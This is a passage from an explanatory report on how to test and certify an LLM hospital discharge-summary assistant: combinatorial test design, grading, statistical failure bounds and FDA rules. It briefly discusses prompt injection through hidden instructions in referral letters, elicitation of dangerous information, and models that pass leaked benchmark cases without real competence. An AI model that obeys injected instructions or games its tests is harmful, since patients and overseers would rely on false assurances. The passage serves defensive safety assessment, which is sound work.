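The constraint adds one test to the plan for pairs, because the impossible pair occurs in only one of the 25 tests and the team can replace that test with two, each keeping one half of the pair. Adding a dimension also adds few tests. Including the number of drugs a patient takes, which affected the NHS system's accuracy, would raise the total from 15,625 to 78,125 combinations, but a construction in Colbourn (2004), *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays*, covers every pair of values across the seven dimensions in 29 tests.

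The drawback of this saving is that only five of the 25 tests involve a clotting inhibitor, and only one of those has the key fact in free text.

### What pairwise coverage assumes

Testing pairs of conditions works if one or two conditions are enough to trigger a failure. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo give the example of a microwave oven that fails when the power is set to "High" and the time to 20 minutes. Any plan that covers all pairs will include that combination.

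Their evidence includes 342 US recalls of software-controlled medical devices, 109 of which had reports detailed enough to show what triggered the fault. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97 per cent of those faults, and the most complicated one needed four conditions to trigger it. Testing pairs was less effective on the planning software of a NASA spacecraft, where it detected over 80 per cent of some kinds of flaw but only about half of the bugs in the engine and interface. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards institute where Kuhn worked, says pairs are not enough and recommends covering combinations of four to six factors. Covering every combination of four factors for the assistant would take 625 tests.

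Kuhn and colleagues studied conventional software, and their argument applies only when each input has a small set of distinct values and the software's behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. Language models fit both conditions poorly, and their randomness adds another problem.

The microwave fails every time someone enters the bad combination, but the assistant may produce a correct draft from a record once and a wrong one from the same record the next time. The team therefore has to run each test several times.

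A tester who uses one note to cover the value "full sentences" also assumes that other notes in full sentences would give the same result. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of assumption on triage, the decision whether a patient can stay at home, needs to be seen or needs a test. They used a model to make the tone of cases more colourful or more anxious, or to change or remove the patient's gender. They then compared five language models with ten physicians. GPT-4o answered 91.7 per cent of the original questions correctly, slightly more than the physicians, but its accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when the tone was colourful.

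A rewrite can accidentally change the medical facts, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation had stayed the same. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points on average, and that of two smaller models fell by 13 and 14, while the physicians' accuracy barely changed. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) had reported a similar difference between models and clinicians. All five models are now old and newer ones may be less affected by rewrites, but the team would have to show this for its own product.

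The order in which a model receives information can matter too. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* changed the order of the options in multiple-choice questions and found many failures in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an even older model. The assistant's retrieval software returns notes in some order, but none of the six dimensions includes it. A covering array covers only the factors the team has listed, so it can include every pair on the list and still miss failures caused by the order of the notes.

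*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for testing small combinations. The researchers altered images and sentences in one or two ways at a time, measured how often a model still classified them correctly, and used the results to predict its accuracy under three or four changes at once. The overall estimates were off by less than 7 per cent. This suggests that large combinations are often predictable from small ones, but it does not justify 25 single runs. Each of their tests used thousands of model runs, the models sorted inputs into classes instead of writing text, and a good overall estimate can hide one very bad combination.

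The team can test the most severe hazards more thoroughly. It could fix the drug class as clotting inhibitors, test every combination of record quality, length of stay and doctor's behaviour, and run each test several times. Covering every combination takes 125 tests, or 120 without the impossible ones. Testing only pairs may be enough for minor hazards.

The team can also search for failures. The STELLAR software of Sorokin and colleagues, most of whom work at BMW, starts with 20 random combinations of features, scores the system's answers, and then recombines and alters the inputs that produced the worst ones. On a general safety test and two in-car navigation assistants, it found on average 2.5 times as many failures as existing methods. A search like this is a good way to find new rows for the worksheet, but it gives little evidence of how often failures occur in practice because it concentrates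 on difficult inputs.

### Three published taxonomies

A manufacturer might prefer to adopt existing categories. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) proposes six categories. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) uses nine for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model fail. *MedFailBench* (Ozkan, 2026) labels each case with a severity and one of six "safety gates", the kinds of safety boundary an answer can break.

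| | Zhou | Feier and colleagues | Ozkan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the categories | One author with experience of testing clinical research software | Three clinicians with experience in AI safety | One hospital doctor |
| How | Grouped concerns from the literature and from one product | Drew on medical benchmarks and safety frameworks | Drew on patterns of reasoning in general internal medicine |
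| Hazard analysis of a product | None | None | None |
| Size | 6 categories, no published test set | 9 categories, over 150 subdomains, 690 scenarios used | 6 gates, 44 invented cases |
| Results | None | Average scores from 0.791 to 0.984 for 11 models | None |

Zhou's categories are factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability after changes, and misuse. The omitted allergy, the warfarin, the wrong follow-up date and the missing "suspicious" would all go into the first category. If the team divided its tests equally among the six, a sixth of the tests would cover those failures. Zhou's suggested tests are more useful to the team than the categories. One is to plant invented names and record numbers in the files and check whether they appear where they should not. Another is to rerun a fixed set of tests whenever the model, the instructions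 or the retrieval software changes.

Of the three, only Feier and colleagues report results, which show why an average is a poor measure of safety. Claude Opus 4.1 had a higher average than GPT-4o (0.973 versus 0.948 out of 1), but it scored 0 on at least one scenario, while GPT-4o never scored below 0.47. The categories are harder to interpret because the description lists nine, including clinical accuracy, privacy and toxicity, but the results also give scores for billing, liability and "information flow", which are not on that list. The 690 scenarios cover more than 150 subdomains, so each subdomain has fewer than five on average.

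Ozkan's cases come closest to a hazard list because each describes a specific clinical danger, most often a failure to send someone for urgent care. Severity is rated from 1 (awkward wording) to 5 (an unsafe action or false reassurance). Because 23 of the 44 cases rate 5 and none rates 1 or 2, the set cannot show whether graders can tell trivial errors from dangerous ones. Four cases still lack a gate. Ozkan presents the set as a tool for inspection and does not claim that it validates a model.

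The team could use all three as checklists after it has built its own taxonomy. The privacy tests, for example, might reveal a gap in an analysis focused on drugs.

### Grading the results

Ordinary software can apply some of the pass criteria. If the assistant produces its medication list in a fixed format, a program can check whether warfarin is on it. For the navigation assistants, Sorokin and colleagues similarly used a program to check details of the recommended places against the request, and a language model to judge the rest.

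Free text needs a grader with a rubric, a written guide to what to look for and how to score it. Feier and colleagues scored answers on seven dimensions and combined them into one number. A combined score can mislead for severe hazards. A summary that got full marks on six of seven equally weighted points and failed the seventh by listing warfarin would score 0.86, but it should fail outright.

Clinicians, the obvious graders, disagree with one another. Gourabathina and colleagues had three physicians answer each question independently and took the majority answer as correct. On the original cases, the physicians matched the majority 90.5 per cent of the time. A two-to-one split still counts as two matches out of three, so this implies that they disagreed on more than a quarter of the questions. No physician saw two versions of the same case, a sensible precaution because anyone who spots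 the altered detail may try to be consistent.

An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, is much cheaper. Feier and colleagues used GPT-5 and had people review 760 of the roughly 7,600 answers, including every high-risk scenario. The judge tended to overrate answers whose sympathetic tone hid a missing safety step, for example in cases of chest pain or suicidal thoughts. GPT-5 was also one of the eleven models tested, and it came second. This does not prove favouritism, but a manufacturer should use a judge from a different supplier than the model it is testing. Doctors should also grade every severe scenario and a random sample of the answers that the judge passed, since errors among those would otherwise go unnoticed.

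Before relying on any graders, the team should measure how well they agree. Simple percentages are misleading when failures are rare. Suppose two doctors grade the same 100 summaries, each fails 10, and they give the same verdict on 90. That sounds good, but they agree on only 5 of the 15 summaries that at least one of them failed. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

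If each doctor passes 90 per cent of summaries at random, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent by chance. With an observed agreement of 90 per cent, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, which is only moderate. A low kappa may mean that the criterion is vague, so the team should rewrite it and have the doctors grade again before blaming the doctors. Ozkan has not yet measured agreement but is recruiting a second clinician to do so.

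### How taxonomies go wrong

Categories often overlap. Zhou acknowledges that the six categories are not mutually exclusive, since a malicious prompt can produce both a false statement and a privacy breach. Feier and colleagues have separate categories for clinical accuracy, medical errors, and safety and reliability, and a missed drug interaction could belong to any of them. A category's score then depends partly on how someone sorted the scenarios. To see how serious the overlap is, the team can ask two people to sort the same scenarios separately and calculate kappa to measure their agreement. When an incident involves several hazards, the team can count each scenario under one main hazard and link it to the others.

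Teams also tend to choose categories that are easy to test. Zhou rates checks for refusals and leaked identifiers as highly automatable, but says that interpreting bias tests requires experts. A team in a hurry could easily write hundreds of refusal tests for an assistant that mostly summarises records and seldom has to refuse anything. Counting the scenarios for each hazard and severity will reveal the imbalance, because the severe hazards will have few tests or none. A category that every version of the product passes is another warning sign, although it may mean that the product is good at that task.

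Finally, scenarios can leak into a model's training data. Ozkan's cases are public, so future models may learn them. A model that has seen a case can give the right answer without being able to handle a similar patient. If the model does better on the original cases than on new versions with different names, drugs and dates, that suggests a leak. *Addressing Data Leakage in HumanEval Using Combinatorial Test Design* (2024) produced such versions of a well-known programming test by turning its tasks into templates and filling them in systematically. The assistant's team can do the same with its patient records, but a doctor should check that the new versions are no harder than the old ones, because a harder case would also lower the score. The team should also keep its own scenarios private. It sends them to the model's supplier every time it runs a test, so the contract should forbid the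 supplier from training on them.

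## What passing the scenarios does and does not guarantee

Suppose the discharge assistant passes every scenario in the team's taxonomy, and the manufacturer concludes that it is safe. That conclusion follows only if five things are true:

1. The categories include every kind of situation that could lead to harm.
2. The tests in each category fairly represent that category.
3. The graders catch every failure.
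4. The hospital runs the same system that the manufacturer tested.
5. Real use resembles the tests.

No real product meets all five conditions perfectly. Even one that did could still fail after release, because a limited number of passes cannot rule out a rare failure.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the assistant fails on a share p of all summaries, and the team tests it on n independent summaries, so that each has chance p of failing regardless of the results on the others. The chance that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 per cent, the chance that 300 tests all pass is only 4.9 per cent, and it is even lower if p is higher. If all 300 tests pass, the manufacturer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

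The general rule comes from setting the chance of a clean run to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The table applies this to a hospital group that produces 100,000 summaries a year and whose doctors need ten minutes to grade each test.

| Passes without a failure | Failure rate is below | Failures a year this still allows | Grading time |
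|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 5,000 hours |

The 95 per cent confidence level means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would produce such a clean run at most one time in 20. It does not mean that this assistant's failure rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below the bound. That probability also depends on how good such assistants usually are.

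Drug companies use this rule for side effects that nobody had during a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says that regulators require it, but warns that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The assistant's true rate may also be far lower than 3/n, which is an upper limit.

If one of the 300 tests fails, the limit rises to about 1.6 per cent. A team that fixes the fault then needs new tests, because it has just adjusted the assistant to pass the original 300 and would learn little from a clean result on them.

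### Failures too rare to test for

For the allergy chain, the manufacturer's criterion was at most one severe reaction in five years, or 1 in 500,000 summaries. Showing directly that the system meets this criterion would take 1.5 million patients without a severe reaction, which is 15 years of the hospital group's discharges.

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight system that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this limit runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails. Engineers testing it would wait an average of more than a million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

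Butler and Finelli also examined the shortcut of extrapolating from the improvement as programmers fix bugs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. On that trend, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

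Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. The assistant partly shares this advantage, because it can draft test summaries much faster than patients leave hospital. But Butler and Finelli add that somebody also has to check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program. For the assistant, testing speed is limited by the ten minutes a doctor needs to check each summary.

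Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record says about the future. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The observer can therefore be only 50 per cent sure that the program will repeat its record. Counting summaries instead of hours gives almost the same formula. After 1,000 clean summaries, there is a 91 per cent chance that the next 100 will all be clean, but only a 1 per cent chance that the next 100,000 will be.

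A developer's good reputation adds only limited support to a safety claim. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all n products built with a method have succeeded, and nothing else is known about the method, the next product will succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is about 92 per cent, far too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the limit described in the 1993 paper depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can afford. They reject the common reading that the limit is fixed, for example at one failure in 10,000 uses. They also note that cheap computing has made very large numbers of tests possible, so doubts about the software that runs and grades the tests now matter more. An LLM judge could make 30,000 gradings affordable, but its errors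 would then limit what the manufacturer can claim.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

### Evidence from before the tests

One reply is that manufacturers have usually analysed the design and verified some of its parts before testing, and this evidence should reduce the number of tests they need. It is difficult to count this evidence without exaggerating it. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, an assessor states only a belief that the evidence can justify, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the failure rate meets our design goal". Many detailed sets of beliefs about the failure rate are consistent with that statement, and the method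 uses the one that makes the system look worst.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to driverless cars. The zero-failure bound requires 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. An assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, but one who is 10 per cent confident needs 476 million, more than the zero-failure bound requires.

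The same formula applies to the assistant. Suppose the manufacturer wants to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 and its design goal is 1 in a million. If it is 90 per cent confident before testing that the assistant meets the goal, it needs about 7,500 failure-free tests instead of 30,000. At 10 per cent confidence, it needs about 52,000.

The result then depends on whether the 90 per cent confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety systems that do not use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. The software check that compares the draft with the allergy field is one such system. The same confidence in the language model itself would be hard to justify, because nobody has a long record of how often similar models met a goal of one in a million. Prior evidence also does not make the most extreme claims practical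 to test. A fourfold reduction in testing is valuable when it removes 22,500 tests, but Butler and Finelli's example would still need more than a quarter of a million years of testing.

Another reply is to expand use gradually as experience accumulates. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes an argument that developers of driverless cars cannot avoid some "confidence bootstrapping", in which they release a few vehicles, observe them, and use a clean record to justify releasing more. The assistant's manufacturer could start on one ward with a pharmacist who checks every list. After 1,000 clean summaries, the manufacturer has good reason to expect the next 100 to be clean, so it can expand use a little. This approach limits how many patients a mistaken judgment can harm, but it does not prove that the judgment was right.

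### Missing categories

The figures so far assume that the tests are drawn from the full range of situations the assistant will meet. If the taxonomy lacks a category, no number of passes in the other categories will reveal a failure in the missing one. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that a team can test a car in 100 per cent of its scenarios and still not know how likely the car is to crash. Coverage measures only how much of the team's list has been tested.

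The manufacturer cannot prove that it has found every possible failure, but it can reasonably defend its search. It started from harms, which are few, and looked for their causes with several methods that tend to overlook different things. Littlewood and Strigini also observe that faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so any failure a diligent team has missed is probably rare, though it could still be fatal.

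ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, addresses this problem directly. According to Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, it provides a framework for arguing that a vehicle avoids unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". These are cases in which nothing has broken but the design is not good enough for the situation, as on the Mars lander. The standard sorts situations into four areas according to whether they are safe and whether the engineers know about them. For the assistant, they might look like this:

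| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The drug list is up to date, and tests show that the assistant copies it correctly | Only a free-text note says that the surgeons stopped warfarin, and tests show that the assistant sometimes misses it |
| **Unknown** | Nobody has tested notes that mix three languages, but the assistant handles them well | Nobody has noticed that the assistant trusts an old drug list if retrieval returns it last |

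Engineers try to shrink both the known and the unknown unsafe areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. When the team fixes the warfarin error and the assistant passes new tests, that situation moves from known and unsafe to known and safe. Passing the planned scenarios does not shrink the unknown unsafe area, because by definition nobody wrote a scenario for it.

The team can, however, estimate how often unknown failures will turn up. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 summaries from real use, sort the failures into types, and find 12 types that each appear exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* is then

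12 / 1,000 = 1.2 per cent,

so about 1.2 per cent of further summaries will show a type of failure that the reviewers have not yet seen. To see why, pick any of the 1,000 summaries and imagine that the reviewers had read it last. It would have shown them a new type only if its type appears nowhere else in the sample, and this is true of 12 summaries.

*STADS* (2018) applied the estimate to testing software that feeds a program random inputs to try to make it crash. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths through the program had occurred only once, so the next input had about a 7 in a million chance of finding a new path. After a day, the chance was below one in a million. The program had not crashed, and the estimate put an upper limit on the chance that the next input would crash it. That limit applied only to inputs the testing software could generate.

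For the assistant, the estimate makes several assumptions:

- The summaries are a random, independent sample of real use. Scenarios written by the team do not qualify, because the team chose them.
- The sample is large enough. For independent samples of 1,000, a general bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) still allows the unseen share to exceed its average by up to 5.5 percentage points in 19 cases out of 20, so 1.2 per cent is a rough figure.
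- The assistant and the way doctors use it stay the same.
- The reviewers notice failures and sort them finely enough. If they put every error under "wrong information", no type will appear only once and the estimate will fall to zero.

Finer categories can also mislead in the opposite direction. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) applied a related measure to 275 hospital admissions, sorted by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. They estimated that about 95 per cent of admissions fall under diagnoses with fewer than five examples in the data. The figure is high partly because the dataset is small, since few diagnoses can appear five times among 275 admissions. A model may also handle a diagnosis correctly even if the data contain few examples of it.

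The estimate also does not measure severity. The 1.2 per cent could be entirely misspelt street names, or it could include a new way to lose an insulin order. The team should therefore use the estimate to decide whether to keep looking, and assess the severity of each new type as it appears.

### Too few tests, and tests that are too alike

If a manufacturer wants a separate bound for each of 150 categories, showing a failure rate below 1 per cent in each takes 300 tests per category, or 45,000 in total. Feier and colleagues had fewer than five scenarios per subdomain, and even five passes rule out only failure rates above 45 per cent.

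Even 45,000 tests are not enough to support the claim that all 150 bounds hold. Each bound can be wrong up to 5 per cent of the time, so as many as seven or eight could be wrong. To have 95 per cent confidence in the whole set, the team has to divide the 5 per cent among the categories, which leaves 0.05/150, or 1 in 3,000, for each. Since ln 3,000 is about 8, each category needs about 8/0.01 = 800 tests, or about 120,000 in total.

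Few teams have the resources to do this, and most do not need to. A wrong follow-up date warrants less effort than a missed allergy, and a manufacturer that wants to know only the overall failure rate can estimate it from 300 summaries drawn at random from real use.

All these figures assume independent tests. The 36 summaries in the Geneva study covered only four patients. If the model misreads one patient's notes once, it will probably do so again. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of tests by

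1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of tests per patient and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 for unrelated tests to 1 for identical ones. With nine summaries per patient and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.4, so the 36 summaries count as about 11. If all 36 had been flawless, the upper limit on the failure rate would have been about 25 per cent instead of 8. More summaries of the same four patients would hardly have helped, because with this correlation they could never count as more than about 13.

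Doubts about whether tests are independent can matter more as the tests accumulate. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compared an assessor who assumes independence with a cautious one who does not. At first, passes raised both assessors' confidence about equally. Later, the first assessor approached certainty, while the cautious one's confidence peaked and then fell towards zero. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), the same thing happened when the assessor had only weak evidence from before the tests. Confidence can fall because a very long run of passes is also what one would expect from tests so similar that one pass makes the next almost certain.

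The falling confidence comes from a deliberately pessimistic method that few assessors would use in practice. But Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, report earlier findings that even small departures from independence can change the result significantly. The assistant's team should therefore grade summaries for new patients from different wards before grading more for the same patients.

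Running the assistant repeatedly on one record is useful for measuring how often it fails on that record. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each of several hundred requests would draw dangerous information out of a model. They fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities on a suitable scale and extended it to predict the highest probability among tens of thousands of requests. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. The assistant's manufacturer could use the same method to forecast the failure rate on the worst record in a year's discharges. A factor of ten is a wide margin when an error could be fatal, but the forecast is better than assuming that the test set contains the worst record the assistant will ever process.

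### Graders who miss failures

When a drug trial reports no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. For the assistant, the answer depends on the graders. If the true failure rate is p and the graders catch 90 per cent of failures, they will record failures at a rate of 0.9 × p. After 300 passes, 0.9 × p is below 1 per cent, so p is below about 1.1 per cent. The graders' misses therefore raise the bound only slightly, and the manufacturer can easily compensate by running about 10 per cent more tests.

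Human graders may be much worse than this. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 reviewers judged whether patients had suffered harm from their care. The average reviewer caught an estimated 65 per cent of the true cases. At that rate, the assistant's limit would rise to 1.5 per cent. The weakest reviewer caught under 6 per cent, which would put the limit at 18 per cent. The assistant's graders should do better, because checking whether a summary lists warfarin as stopped is easier than judging whether care harmed a patient.

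The average reviewer also saw harm in 18 per cent of the cases where there was none. At that rate, a grader would fail about 54 of 300 perfect summaries. If 300 real summaries all pass, the manufacturer should therefore check whether its graders are lenient before relying on the result.

Dividing by the catch rate works only if graders miss all kinds of failure equally often. Suppose they notice every invented drug but never a missing allergy. They might catch 90 per cent of failures overall, yet 300 passes would give no evidence about missing allergies. The team should therefore test its graders with planted errors of each severe type, as it does with the reviewing doctors.

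It should also record what went wrong in each failed test. Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied software that decides when a driverless car must intervene. If the records don't distinguish needless interventions from missed dangers, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to be cautious. Recording only "summary failed" likewise mixes harmless errors with lethal ones.

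### The version in the hospital

A manufacturer can defend the fourth condition by freezing every part of the configuration and checking it at each site. When something does change, the old results may still have some value as evidence, and Zhao and colleagues worked out how much for their driverless car.

Suppose the first version has driven the 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the second version is no worse, it needs no further testing. At 99 per cent certainty, it needs another 19 million miles. At 80 per cent, it needs about 170 million, more than the first version needed in total. The second version can need more because the assessor had strong prior confidence only in the first, and believes only that the second is probably no worse.

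A supplier's report that its new model scores higher on general benchmarks would hardly justify 99 per cent confidence that the model is no worse at noticing that a drug has been stopped. If the manufacturer has no better evidence, it should plan to repeat most of the tests on the severe hazards.

### Real use, and people who want a failure

An *operational profile* states how often each kind of input occurs in real use. If kind i makes up a share wᵢ of all summaries and fails at a rate pᵢ, then

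overall failure rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

A test set whose proportions don't match those in actual use can make a system seem safer than the evidence supports. Suppose wards that record allergies in free text produce 40 per cent of the summaries but get only 30 of the 300 tests. Even if all 300 tests pass, the failure rate on those wards could still be as high as about 10 per cent. Failures there could then affect 4 per cent of all summaries, four times the 1 per cent limit that 300 passes seem to support.

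The formula is also the best argument for testing scenarios. Suppose hospital records show that 1 patient in 2,000 is bleeding and has an order to stop warfarin that appears only in a free-text note. A random sample of 300 summaries would probably include no such patient. If the team instead writes 300 varied records of this kind and the assistant passes them all, it fails on fewer than 1 per cent of such records, and fewer than 1 summary in 200,000 will wrongly list warfarin for this reason. A random sample would need 600,000 passes to support the same figure.

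Without the profile, a team can waste effort on the wrong failures. Zhao and colleagues (2025) cite a study of large IBM systems in which many of the bugs would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing a hundred of these may improve safety less than removing one that causes a failure every five years. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither scenario testing nor random testing is always better. For the assistant, the severity of a failure matters as well as its frequency.

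A profile is valid only for the place and time it describes. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Each hospital therefore needs its own profile, but the manufacturer can often reuse the failure rate for each kind of record and change only how much weight each kind gets.

The method fails against deliberate attackers, because they choose inputs that cause failures. A referral letter containing hidden instructions to the model might turn up by accident in one summary in ten million, but an attacker can send one at any time. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, by the same arithmetic that gives the zero-failure bound. Jones and colleagues' forecasts do not solve this problem, because they are based on the assumption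 that attackers do not adapt to what they learn.

The manufacturer can test a fixed set of known attacks and report how many succeed, but the result is weak evidence of how the system will handle new ones. The manufacturer has to rely more on limits that hold whatever text the model receives to defend against attackers, such as software that refuses to send an unsigned list.

### What the manufacturer can claim

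| Claim | Can the taxonomy support it? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This version passed these scenarios | Yes | Complete test records |
| The team tested every hazard on its list | Yes | A link from each hazard to a scenario |
| The assistant fails on under 1% of the records in one category | With added assumptions | 300 independent passes on representative records, and graders who rarely miss a failure |
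| Under 1% of summaries in this hospital will fail | With added assumptions | The same, plus an operational profile and an unchanged system |
| About 1.2% of further summaries will show a new type of failure | With added assumptions | A random sample of real summaries, sorted consistently into types |
| The results still apply after a model update | With added assumptions | Strong evidence that the new model is no worse on each severe hazard |
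| Fewer than 1 patient in 500,000 will have a severe allergic reaction | No | Data on what pharmacists, family doctors and patients do after discharge |
| The list of hazards is complete | No | Nothing can prove this, though monitoring real use can reveal gaps |
| No attacker can cause a failure | No | Enforced limits on what the system can do, and these cover only the failures that somebody wrote a rule for |
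| The assistant is safe | No | A judgment about which risks are acceptable, with evidence for each |

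## What the US Food and Drug Administration asks for

A manufacturer first judges whether its device's remaining risks are acceptable, but the FDA can keep the device off the US market if it disagrees. Most of the agency's binding rules predate language models. Its August 2026 discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or other content) may shape later rules but is not binding.

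### When a summarising tool is a device

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, says the FDA does not typically regulate AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling and billing. Because classification depends on intended use, the same language model can be part of a medical device in one product but not in another.

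Congress also exempted some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must work with medical information but not analyse images or signals, and the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. According to *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the agency also considers whether the software supports or replaces the professional's judgment.

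A tool that only condenses ward notes into a draft for a doctor to correct is therefore probably not a device. The discharge assistant's proposals to change drugs are harder to classify. They might qualify for the exemption if the screen shows the notes and reasons behind each proposal and the doctor has time to read them. If the screen showed only "stop amitriptyline", the doctor could not review the basis for the proposal. Sending the medication list to a pharmacy is an action rather than a recommendation, so this exemption would not cover it. The manufacturer can ask the FDA before it submits anything, but it should plan for the function that proposes drug changes to count as a device.

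### The rules in force

The FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate) and class III (high). Most new devices that need its review take one of three routes. In a 510(k) submission, the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. If no predicate exists and the risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can make a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to create a new type of device. Most class III devices need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to demonstrate safety and effectiveness directly, usually with clinical data. The assistant's maker would probably need a De Novo request unless it finds a predicate that also proposes drug changes.

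ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality systems, has been part of US law since 2 February 2026, when the Quality Management System Regulation took effect. It requires manufacturers to manage risk as they design and produce a device, and to include the results in the design inputs, which are the requirements the design must meet. The standard cites ISO 14971 as a source for a method but doesn't require its use. Hazard analysis is therefore a legal duty, but manufacturers can choose between FMEA, STPA and other methods.

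FDA guidance contains nonbinding recommendations, but a manufacturer that departs from them should expect questions. In its 2023 guidance on software submissions, the agency asks for a risk management plan, a risk assessment and a risk management report. It published broader draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025, and a manufacturer should check whether a final version has replaced the draft before relying on its wording.

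### What the FDA cleared in December 2025

On 25 June 2026 the company UpDoc announced that the FDA had cleared what it called the first software device with patient-facing LLMs, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) identifies the clearance as K253281. The FDA's database entry, *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025), shows that the agency cleared the device on 23 December 2025 as a drug dose calculator. Neither the clearance letter nor the agency's review mentions a language model, so only the company's statement supports the claim that the device uses one.

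FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician sets the insulin doses, the rules for adjusting them and the glucose targets. The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms, and the software calculates the next dose from the clinician's plan. The predicate was d-Nav, an insulin calculator with a keypad. According to the company's summary in FDA (2025), UpDoc's main additions were voice and chat for entering data and extra safety features for reported symptoms. UpDoc submitted a software risk analysis, test results and studies of whether people could use the app safely, but no clinical testing.

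Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions, infers from patents and public records in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that UpDoc uses a language model to extract facts from the conversation and passes them to fixed dosing rules. If so, the main danger would be that the model extracts a wrong fact. For example, a patient might say "one-fifteen" and the app might record 150. A reading of 115 is within a typical target range of 80 to 130, but 150 is above it and could lead to more insulin than the patient needs. By default, UpDoc limits each change in dose to 20 per cent, which would reduce the effect of the error but not prevent it.

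The clearance is a useful precedent for products in which ordinary software makes the clinical decision, but a weak one for free text. The assistant's maker could copy the design by having ordinary software build the medication list from the hospital's order system and letting the model write only the narrative, but the list would still omit a stop order recorded only in a surgeon's note.

### The discussion paper and its origins

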